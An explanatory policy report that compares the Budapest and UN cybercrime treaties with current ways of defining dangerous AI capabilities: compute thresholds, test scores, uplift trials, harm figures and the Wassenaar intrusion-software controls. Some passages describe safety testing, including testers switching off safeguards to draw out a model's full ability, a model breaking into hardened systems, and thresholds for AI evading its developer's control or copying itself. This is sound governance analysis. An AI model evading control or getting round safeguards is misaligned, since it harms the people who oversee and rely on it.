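# What cybercrime treaty negotiations teach about defining dangerous AI capabilities in an international agreement

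## The two cybercrime treaties

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if people misused it or lost control of it, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Governments that want to restrict such capabilities by international agreement need a definition that covers them without restricting the scientists, engineers and testers who work with the same systems for good reasons. Governments have faced a similar drafting task twice with computer crime. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights and law organisation separate from the European Union, produced the Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, in 2001. The United Nations General Assembly adopted its own Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024.

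### What a criminal-law treaty does

Governments that join a criminal-law treaty promise to put certain offences into their national law, which their own prosecutors and courts then enforce. *From Budapest to Hanoi*, a comparison of the two treaties by Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025), explains that each state joining the UN convention must legislate for eleven offences. These include breaking into computer systems, intercepting data, damaging data or systems, dealing in tools for those acts, online fraud, and offences involving child sexual abuse material.

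States agree on a common list of offences because computer crime crosses borders while police forces work within their own countries. Many states will extradite a suspect or hand over evidence only if the conduct is a crime in both countries, a condition called dual criminality. States that define hacking the same way can act on each other's requests, but if their definitions differ, a suspect may be safe in one of them. The wording of an offence therefore determines which foreign investigations a state will assist, as well as who goes on trial at home.

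Both treaties also require states to give police the legal power to make a company keep data that it would otherwise delete, to make it hand data over, to search computers and, under stated conditions, to intercept communications in transit. States must also use these powers to help one another. Mutual legal assistance is the formal help that one state gives another in gathering evidence, as when a prosecutor in Brazil asks the French authorities to obtain a suspect's messages from a company in Paris. Under the UN convention, this help extends to electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum penalty of at least four years in prison under national law, whether or not it involves a computer.

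### Signing, ratifying and opting out

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. First it signs to announce that it intends to join, which binds it to little beyond a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose before it ratifies. It then commits itself by ratifying, which means completing whatever its constitution requires, usually a vote in parliament, and depositing a document to that effect with the organisation that keeps the treaty. A state that never signed can join in a single step, called accession. The treaty enters into force, binding the states that have ratified it, when their number reaches a figure fixed in the text. That figure was five for the Budapest Convention and is forty for the UN convention.

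A state can also join a treaty in part by making a reservation, a statement, usually made when it signs or ratifies, that it does not accept a particular provision or accepts it only in a narrower form. The Dutch government's treaty register lists some reservations to the UN convention (Verdragenbank, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*). Qatar declined to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflict with Islamic law, national legislation and Qatari values. Azerbaijan used an option in the article on illegal access to criminalise unauthorised entry into a computer system only where the intruder gets past security measures in order to obtain data, or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. Reservations can also limit police powers. New Zealand, when it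 joined the Budapest Convention in August 2025, reserved the right not to offer surveillance warrants for traffic data (the record of who communicated with whom, and when) for offences that carry less than seven years in prison, according to the same register's change log (Treaty Database, *Convention on Cybercrime*).

Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, the three states with registered ratifications of the UN convention, all opted out of the clause that lets another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. If one of them interprets an offence more broadly than its partners do, the court will not be able to correct that interpretation.

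The Council of Europe publishes explanatory reports alongside its treaties, in which the drafters explain article by article what they meant. These reports do not bind courts, but judges and legislators consult them, and much of the Budapest Convention's protection for security testers depends on its report. The UN convention was adopted without one. According to the machine transcript in United Nations' *CCPCJ35* (2026), the cybercrime chief of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which served as secretariat to the negotiations, told the UN crime commission in June 2026 that the office had begun work on a record of the drafting and a guide for legislators.

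The Budapest Convention has two protocols, which are further treaties attached to it that bind only the states that join them. The 2003 protocol covers racist and xenophobic acts committed through computers, and the 2022 protocol speeds up the exchange of electronic evidence. Adding to a treaty can be as slow as making one. More than fifty states have signed the 2022 protocol, but only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica had ratified it by April 2026, according to the chronology in the Council of Europe's *Milestones*.

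### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe decided in 1997 to negotiate a treaty on computer crime and asked a committee of government experts to draft it. The group was small and mostly European, with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa as invited participants. Russia, then a member of the Council, also took part. The convention opened for signature on 23 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004, and the United States ratified it in 2006.

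The Budapest Convention has since spread well beyond Europe. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026, and the Dutch register lists later accessions by Seychelles in September and Kazakhstan in October, which brings the total to 84. A state outside the Council of Europe must be invited to join. The Council first examines its criminal law, police powers and safeguards for rights. All existing parties must then agree to the invitation, and the Council's Committee of Ministers must approve it by a two-thirds majority. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo credit this procedure with ensuring that every new party meets a minimum legal standard.

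The same procedure and the short list of original drafters contributed to the main complaint against the treaty. Some governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America regarded it as a European text they had been asked to accept without having had a say in it. India, China and Russia stayed out. South Africa signed in 2001 but later decided against ratifying, citing its sovereignty. Russia said it objected to Article 32, which lets investigators in one country access certain data stored in another without going through the second country's authorities. An October 2025 article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, treats that objection as a pretext. According to the article, Russia wanted a treaty that would give governments control over information inside their borders, an aim most members of the Budapest group did not share.

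Civil-liberties groups disliked the Budapest text as well. Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* notes that the treaty "faced stakeholder rejection when concluded", although its defenders now call it the gold standard. Some of the loudest complaints about the UN convention therefore repeat earlier complaints about the Budapest treaty.

### The UN convention

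Russia began pressing for a worldwide treaty in earnest at a UN crime congress in Brazil in April 2010. Other governments would agree only to a group of experts, which met seven times between 2011 and 2021 and never settled whether a treaty was needed. While the group was still meeting, Russia circulated a complete draft convention to the UN membership in 2017, and in 2019 it joined allied governments in putting a resolution before the General Assembly to open negotiations. The United States and the European countries opposed the resolution because they preferred that everyone join the Budapest Convention. It passed by 79 votes to 60, which was enough under the Assembly's rules even though well under half of the UN's 193 members had voted for it.

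The committee that negotiated the text first met in early 2022, days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Western states had already lost a vote over the chair. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo nevertheless judge that the chair, the Algerian ambassador Faouzia Boumaiza-Mebarki, ran the talks fairly. Eight rounds followed over nearly three years. Russia, China, Iran and, on some points, India wanted a long list of offences, including speech that governments consider extremist. Most of the states in the Budapest group wanted strong conditions on police powers and a short list of offences confined to computer crime.

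Delegates were still arguing about which crimes to cover when the last session opened in August 2024. On the final day Iran, with Russian support, forced seven votes to try to remove human rights safeguards. No earlier UN negotiation on a crime treaty had needed a vote. Only about twenty countries sided with Iran each time. The committee then adopted the whole text by consensus, and the General Assembly did the same on 24 December 2024.

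Russia got a UN cybercrime treaty, but not the one it had drafted. The adopted text takes its offences, investigative powers and many of its cooperation provisions from the Budapest Convention, often word for word. Russia's objection to the term "cybercrime" led to a compromise, a full title of more than thirty words. The General Assembly resolution that adopted the convention also provided for talks on a protocol with further crimes, which gave the states that lost on offences another chance to add them. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that the Chinese and Russian proposals for the protocol include offences involving AI, although the convention's technology-neutral wording can already cover crimes committed with AI's help.

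### Where the UN convention stands

Seventy-two signatories signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Observers had expected about thirty. The signatories included Vietnam, Russia and China, as well as the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia. A dozen human rights organisations had asked governments not to sign, and most technology companies stayed away from the ceremony. The British and Australian governments argued that they could do more to shape the treaty's use from inside. Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists later signatures by Germany in June 2026, Canada in July, and thirteen states in four days of late September, including India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway.

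Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories and three ratifications on 4 December 2026. Four days later the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Казахстан ратифицировал Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026), reported 97 signatories, with Bolivia the newest, and said Kazakhstan had become the fourth state to ratify after its president signed a ratification law. A ratification counts toward the convention's entry into force only once the state has deposited it with the UN, and the convention enters into force on the ninetieth day after the fortieth deposit. At three or four ratifications a year, that would take about a decade, although ratifications often come closer together once parliaments have had time to act. States can sign until 31 December 2026 and can still accede after that.

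The United States has not joined the convention. Its delegation supported the text in the General Assembly, but in June 2026 its representative told the UN crime commission that the country was "continuing its review" and saw no case for a protocol. Russia has not ratified the convention either. It plans to submit it to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026).

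Until the fortieth deposit, only the Budapest Convention is in force. A state can belong to both treaties, and thirty-two of the states that signed in Hanoi were already parties to the Budapest Convention.

### Attack and defence use the same techniques

Negotiators at the Council of Europe and the UN both faced one difficulty, which was that people who defend computers do much the same things as people who attack them. A penetration tester hired to break into a company's network looks for unguarded entry points, guesses passwords and runs code that exploits a flaw, as a thief would. A password cracker can recover an owner's lost password or give a criminal someone else's. An independent researcher who finds a hole in a bank's website may not have had permission to look.

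A treaty that prohibits a technique therefore prohibits its use in defence as well as in attack. Both treaties address this mainly by asking whether the person acted intentionally and "without right", their phrase for acting with no permission, legal authority or recognised legal defence. Small differences in this wording can decide a case. Under Azerbaijan's reservation, a researcher who enters a system out of curiosity and reports the flaw to its owner has a fair argument that he committed no crime. In a state that adopted the article without any such condition, he would have to show that he had a right to enter the system.

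The difficulty is greater for someone drafting rules for AI. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a widely used program is equally useful to an engineer who wants to repair it and a thief who wants to break in, and much of the knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon would also help a vaccine developer. To find out whether a system will help with a weapon, safety testers have to try to get that help from it. AI companies and some governments now use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of measured ability at which a safeguard starts to apply. These thresholds take effect before there is a defendant, so they can't depend on a defendant's intent as a cybercrime prosecution can.

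## How dangerous AI capabilities are defined today

Most of the existing wording a treaty drafter would draw on comes from AI companies. Anthropic published its first policy built on capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs by May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a British research centre, describes the company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

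Definitions of dangerous AI capabilities differ most in what someone has to measure to apply them. This may be the computing power used to train a model, its test scores, or the harm its use would probably cause. It may also be uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with ordinary resources such as a search engine.

### Computing power

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on those who make "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, as a chatbot can. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 51*. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve.

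Proving that a model has such capabilities takes testing, so the Act also sets a threshold based on training computation. A developer falls under the rules by default if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can contest this by showing, based on the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

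California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning or other later training by the developer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a full safety framework.

A training-compute threshold suits a treaty in one respect, because developers know before training starts how much computing they will use, and outsiders can estimate it from the chips and electricity. California's legislature also told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definition every year and to prefer wording that lets developers know early whether the law covers them and lets others check.

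But computing power is an input, and developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount. The EU's lawmakers expected this. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the threshold should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and regulators should supplement it with benchmarks. In both laws, the threshold determines only which developers have to look for dangers. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, lists four dangers that signatories must always assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

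### Test scores

A test score is closer to what a drafter cares about. Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method, and a treaty could restrict any model that scores above a given threshold.

The three companies instead describe an ability in words and treat scores as evidence of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It is Critical if it can, without human help, produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many important, well-protected systems. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

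The Chinese company Moonshot has since shown how a pass mark could fail. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

Removing the material raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, but the older model had failed 67% of it. Most of the gain in hacking ability remained, probably because it came from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot was selling. If a treaty had banned models that scored above 85%, the filtered model would have been lawful and the unfiltered one unlawful, although both were far better at hacking than anything the company had released before. Developers could also learn to score just below the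 limit by removing whatever material a known test covers.

Moonshot made the model's weights public on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with them and enough hardware can train the model further, including on the kind of material Moonshot left out. A score taken at release doesn't measure what the model can do after that further training.

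### Uplift

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all define dangerous capabilities for biological weapons by what a model adds to a person's abilities. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat, where a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models that give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

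OpenAI and Anthropic each define a higher capability level that covers new weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. A model reaches Anthropic's higher level if a well-funded team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

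| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | Harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | No baseline given | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
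| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | "Severe", with no figure |

The comparison column could matter most in a treaty. Help that a 2023 chatbot could give counts toward the threshold under OpenAI's wording, but it is part of the baseline under Anthropic's wording for new weapons. A model only slightly better than the chatbots of 2023 could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay well short of Anthropic's.

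The baseline is fixed in the past so that developers can't argue that a new model adds little to what is already on the market. Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline for its thresholds but considers other available models when it decides on a release. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". SB 53 limits that argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot doesn't count as a public source.

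### Expected harm

Some definitions start with the amount of harm. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

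The casualty threshold was open to negotiation. It was 100 in an earlier draft, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. As far as the text of the law shows, nobody derived that number or the final one from a theory of what a catastrophe is. States negotiating a treaty would have to bargain over the threshold too.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the EU, uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI explains that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the statute and deals with California's SB 53 in other documents. The policy uses "catastrophic risk"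 in what Anthropic calls the plain meaning, giving existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples.

Governments ultimately want to prevent harm, but it is the hardest of these things to measure beforehand. Assessors must estimate how many people would try to misuse a model, how many would succeed because of it, and what they would then do. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

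### From threshold to verdict

Testers begin with a scenario, such as a science graduate trying to grow a known virus, and break it into tasks they can observe safely, usually with a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one. In an uplift trial, they compare the results of a group working with the model and a control group working without it. When the model works alone, as in most hacking tests, they compare it with earlier models or human experts.

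Testers must also draw out the model's full ability, which the field calls elicitation. A model that refuses to answer, or lacks the right tools, will look harmless in a careless test. Testers therefore switch off safeguards, connect the model to software, give it more computing time and let it try repeatedly. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put far more effort into this than the company does. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, found elicitation in only seven of the twelve companies' policies it lists.

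People make the final judgment about whether a model has dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical ones, so that a model gets a closer look before it reaches a critical threshold. OpenAI describes its decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

An uplift trial in biology shows how hard that judgment can be. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The five tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core steps, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet-only group. That is about four people in one group and five in the other, too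 few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive in a dish), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

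Whether that is "meaningful" assistance or "significant" help is a matter of opinion. The control group could use the internet as it was in 2025, but OpenAI's threshold measures help relative to the tools available in 2021. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the result is not evidence that current models are safe. A trial like this takes months to plan, run and analyse, about as long as the time between model generations.

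Cybersecurity tests are faster. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company suspected contamination, meaning that the answers may have been in the model's training data, and built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra clearly beat OpenAI's previous model on the new test and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both. On 1 September OpenAI declared the model Critical.

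The perfect score did not settle the matter, because a benchmark on which the best model gets everything right cannot be used to distinguish it from a better one. The assessment also relied heavily on the experts' findings. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened safeguards, then released the model but restricted its most advanced hacking functions to a limited group of testers and defenders. A treaty that banned every model above the Critical line would have banned a product that is now on general sale.

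### The speed of AI research

All three companies also have a threshold for AI that does AI research, because a model that speeds up this research could bring the other dangers sooner. Google DeepMind's highest level is a model that can "fully automate the work" of any Google research team trying to make AI more capable, at about the same cost. Anthropic's threshold is a model that can do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff, at up to five times the cost.

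Anthropic and OpenAI also define the threshold by speed. Anthropic sets it at a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. In the company's example, a normal year brings three times more computing power and algorithms three times better, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring two normal years of progress, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI sets its Critical threshold much higher, at one generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

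A foreign inspector could not check any of this without the company's internal records. The yardsticks also refer to particular firms and years, so a treaty would need a neutral baseline that nobody has yet written.

### Bills in Congress and proposed red lines

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the three main US federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. That would move much of the decision about what counts as dangerous from company staff to public officials. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require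 limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The proposals for international red lines are much shorter. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. In September 2025, scientists, former politicians and organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. No such agreement was in force in early December.

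These red lines are easy for ministers to endorse because they leave the difficult terms undefined. The uplift test, "substantially increase," has no baseline or comparison group, and the harm test, "serious" losses, has no minimum figure. The scientists were reasonably trying to win agreement on principle first, but a prosecutor or inspector could not apply their text as it stands.

### Disagreements and legal force

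The definitions differ in which dangers they cover as well as in the size of the harm. The EU Code includes harmful manipulation among its four risks, but SB 53 omits it. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for it, and OpenAI doubts that testing before release is the right way to address it. Google DeepMind and SB 53 group nuclear weapons with biological ones, while OpenAI only keeps nuclear threats under study, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

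The definitions also differ in how they treat human involvement. SB 53's cyberattack clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude an attack on a hospital in which a gang closely directs the model. Google DeepMind's threshold would cover that case because it is based on how much the model helps an attacker. This difference would matter a great deal to police, whose cases nearly always involve a human suspect.

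A company can declare that its model is below a capability threshold without any outsider's agreement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of DeepMind's latest policy, welcomes the policy's stronger security standard but finds that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Companies can also rewrite their policies at will. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, and OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change its own. Quick revisions are useful while the science is young, but they leave other governments with no fixed commitment to hold a company to.

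None of these definitions binds states internationally. The company policies are voluntary, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. SB 53 binds developers and excludes the lawful activity of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Governments can withdraw other national measures, such as export controls on models, whenever they choose. The AI Act comes closest, since it applies directly in all 27 EU countries and covers foreign companies that offer their models there, but it places no duty on the US or Chinese government. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It requires its parties to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it contains no capability threshold.

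## Choosing what to define: conduct, tools or capabilities

In the cybercrime treaties, a definition determines whom governments can prosecute in their own courts after an offence. The chair of the UN talks stressed that the convention prohibits certain acts by individuals and does not regulate how states behave, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, an account of the final session from a civil-society project on internet governance. An AI agreement would probably bind the governments themselves, which would have to restrain companies before anyone was harmed.

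An AI agreement needs more precise wording than the cybercrime treaties. Those treaties can use a loose phrase like "without right" and leave national law to define it, because a criminal court hears evidence about one act, considers what the defendant knew and resolves doubt in the defendant's favour. Governments would interpret an AI agreement themselves, and some would have a stake in the result. A government whose own company leads the field has reason to read "substantially increase" narrowly, and its rivals may have no court in which to challenge that reading. An AI definition therefore has to rely more on measurements that outsiders can repeat.

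Mistakes in defining AI capabilities would also do more harm than mistakes in defining hacking offences. If a hacking offence is too narrow, a hacker goes free. If it is too broad, a researcher faces trial, but an appeal court or a legislature can correct the mistake. An AI definition that is too broad could take a product away from everyone who uses it, including people who defend hospitals and banks against cyberattacks. One that is too narrow could let a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model, which no authority can then recall. A broad definition does little damage if it only requires a developer to run tests and report the results, but a great deal if it bans the model.

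### Conduct: a list of acts

The UN convention has "cybercrime" in its title and statement of purpose but never defines the word. The Council of Europe's *Provisions of the draft UN treaty*, which sets the text beside the Budapest Convention, shows that the article on terms covers "electronic data", "service provider", "serious crime" and a dozen others. The convention instead lists criminal acts. Illegal access is access to all or part of a system without right, and data interference is the "damaging, deletion, deterioration, alteration or suppression" of data. No offence names a product or a technique. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was rare when the Council of Europe wrote almost the same words in the 2001 Budapest Convention, but a prosecutor can charge it today as illegal access and data interference.

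By leaving "cybercrime" undefined, the negotiators avoided a question that scholars have not settled. Wang (2024), in *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime*, reports that earlier studies treat it as an open-ended concept with an unclear boundary. For example, inciting genocide online may be both a cybercrime and a crime that the International Criminal Court tries. States could agree that breaking into a computer is a crime without agreeing on where the boundary lies.

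Negotiators still argued over the word "cybercrime" at the last session, in August 2024. Most delegations wanted the short title "United Nations Convention Against Cybercrime". Russia objected that states had never agreed on a meaning for "cyber" and that the committee's mandate instead used "information and communications technologies". The American delegation replied that "cybercrime" was the accepted term worldwide and that any reader would know what the treaty covered. The Czech delegation said that cybercrime and "ICT crimes" were different things. The compromise put the short title first and Russia's preferred wording in a long subtitle, but Russia still dissociated itself from the result.

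The articles of the UN convention use Russia's vocabulary in place of the Budapest Convention's "computer system", but this makes little difference to what the offences cover. A computer system under the Budapest Convention is a device, or a linked group of devices, that "performs automatic processing of data" under the control of a program. An information and communications technology system under the UN convention "gathers, stores and performs automatic processing of electronic data". A strict reader could find the UN term slightly narrower, because the system has to do all three. Either term covers a phone, a bank's servers and the data centre that runs an AI model, so a thief who breaks in to copy a model's weights commits illegal access under both treaties.

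The dispute over terms reflected a larger dispute over which crimes to include. Lawyers distinguish cyber-dependent crimes, which are attacks on computers or data, from cyber-enabled crimes, which are older offences, such as fraud, that people now also commit with a computer. "Cybercrime" suggests mainly attacks on computers, but the phrase in the committee's mandate, "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", could cover any crime that someone plans by phone.

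Russia's 2021 draft listed 23 offences, compared with nine in the Budapest Convention. *So Close, So Far* (Bannelier and Lostri, 2024) reports that the working text contained nearly thirty offences in November 2022 and about a dozen in May 2023. Some delegates tried to restore the dropped offences in September 2023. Russia argued that the General Assembly had asked for a "comprehensive" convention, citing the Oxford and Collins dictionary definitions of the word, and that existing laws were too weak against terrorist groups that organise online. Its opponents answered that police cooperate best on crimes that every state defines in the same way, and that a catch-all would make the treaty's scope unclear.

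In February 2024 Russia offered to replace several disputed articles with a single one requiring states to criminalise a long list of acts committed by computer, including terrorism, drug trafficking, extremism, "rehabilitation of Nazism" and inciting suicide. A further clause would have let each state criminalise any other unlawful use of the technology that caused significant damage. The proposal failed, and the adopted convention has eleven offences: eight of the Budapest Convention's nine (it leaves out copyright infringement), plus the grooming of children, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering. A separate article requires states to ensure that crimes already defined in other UN treaties are also crimes when someone commits them with a computer. That met part of Russia's concern about terrorism and trafficking without creating a new offence.

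An AI agreement could run into the same dispute. Few harms need AI the way hacking needs a computer, but AI makes a great many older crimes easier. Governments that wanted extremism in the cybercrime convention could ask for AI-generated extremism in an AI one, and they have already raised AI in their proposals for the cybercrime protocol. The narrow camp's experience suggests that a list has the best chance of being agreed when nearly every state already punishes every act on it.

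### Capability: the "intrusion software" controls

Governments have tried to define a dangerous software capability before, in export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence to send certain items abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It had 41 members at the time, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own law. Every member must consent to changes to a list.

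The Arab Spring uprisings revealed that repressive governments were using Western spyware against dissidents (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Privacy International, a British rights group, and others pressed the British government to act, and in 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other Wassenaar members to add "intrusion software" to the list.

A program had to meet both parts of the definition. First, it had to be "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in defences against untrusted code. Second, it had to extract or alter data, or carry out "modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that outside instructions could run. The execution path is the order in which a program carries out its steps. An attacker who diverts it can make a word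 processor run spyware.

The drafters knew that researchers exchange samples of malicious code to defend against it, so they controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, rather than the intrusion software itself. They also controlled the "technology", or technical know-how, for developing it. Notes to the definition excluded some ordinary tools, including debuggers, which programmers use to find faults in their code.

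*Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argues that the exclusions did not go far enough, because diverting a program's execution path is a basic technique of software engineering. Microsoft's Detours, a widely used code library, does this so that engineers can monitor, debug and patch programs while they run. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path. Bratus and colleagues concluded that the drafters had defined a technique by only one of its uses.

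Detours may not meet the other half of the definition, since Microsoft did not write it to avoid detection. But a software exporter can't rely on winning that argument when the penalty for losing it may be severe. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling exfiltration software instead, meaning software that, without informed permission from the data's creator or the device's user, sends out data it did not create. This wording was closer to the harm, because spyware is useless to a police state unless it sends something back. It also made permission part of the definition, much as "without right" does in the cybercrime treaties.

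In May 2015 the United States published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015). It would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, and it explicitly covered products for penetration testing. Controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything that contained or supported a zero-day exploit. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the country can also count as an export, so a research team with members from three countries might have needed a licence to hold a meeting.

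The draft rule drew nearly 300 comments, most of them critical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warned that it could cover fuzzing (feeding a program random input to find faults) and even the reporting of flaws, which the British version of the same controls did not restrict (EFF 2015). Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told the government that the rule would directly affect his research (Bratus 2015). The Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for software flaws and reports the flaws to the makers, cancelled a hacking contest in Japan, where controls were already in force, because of the complexity of getting licences in time, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

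Privacy International defended the controls in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), maintaining that they did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. That fairly described what the drafters intended. Just Security also took the target to be commercial spyware such as FinFisher, but found that the wording did not clearly separate such spyware from flaw reports or automatic updaters. The American government's own description of the technology entry, which mentioned vulnerability research, supported the critics.

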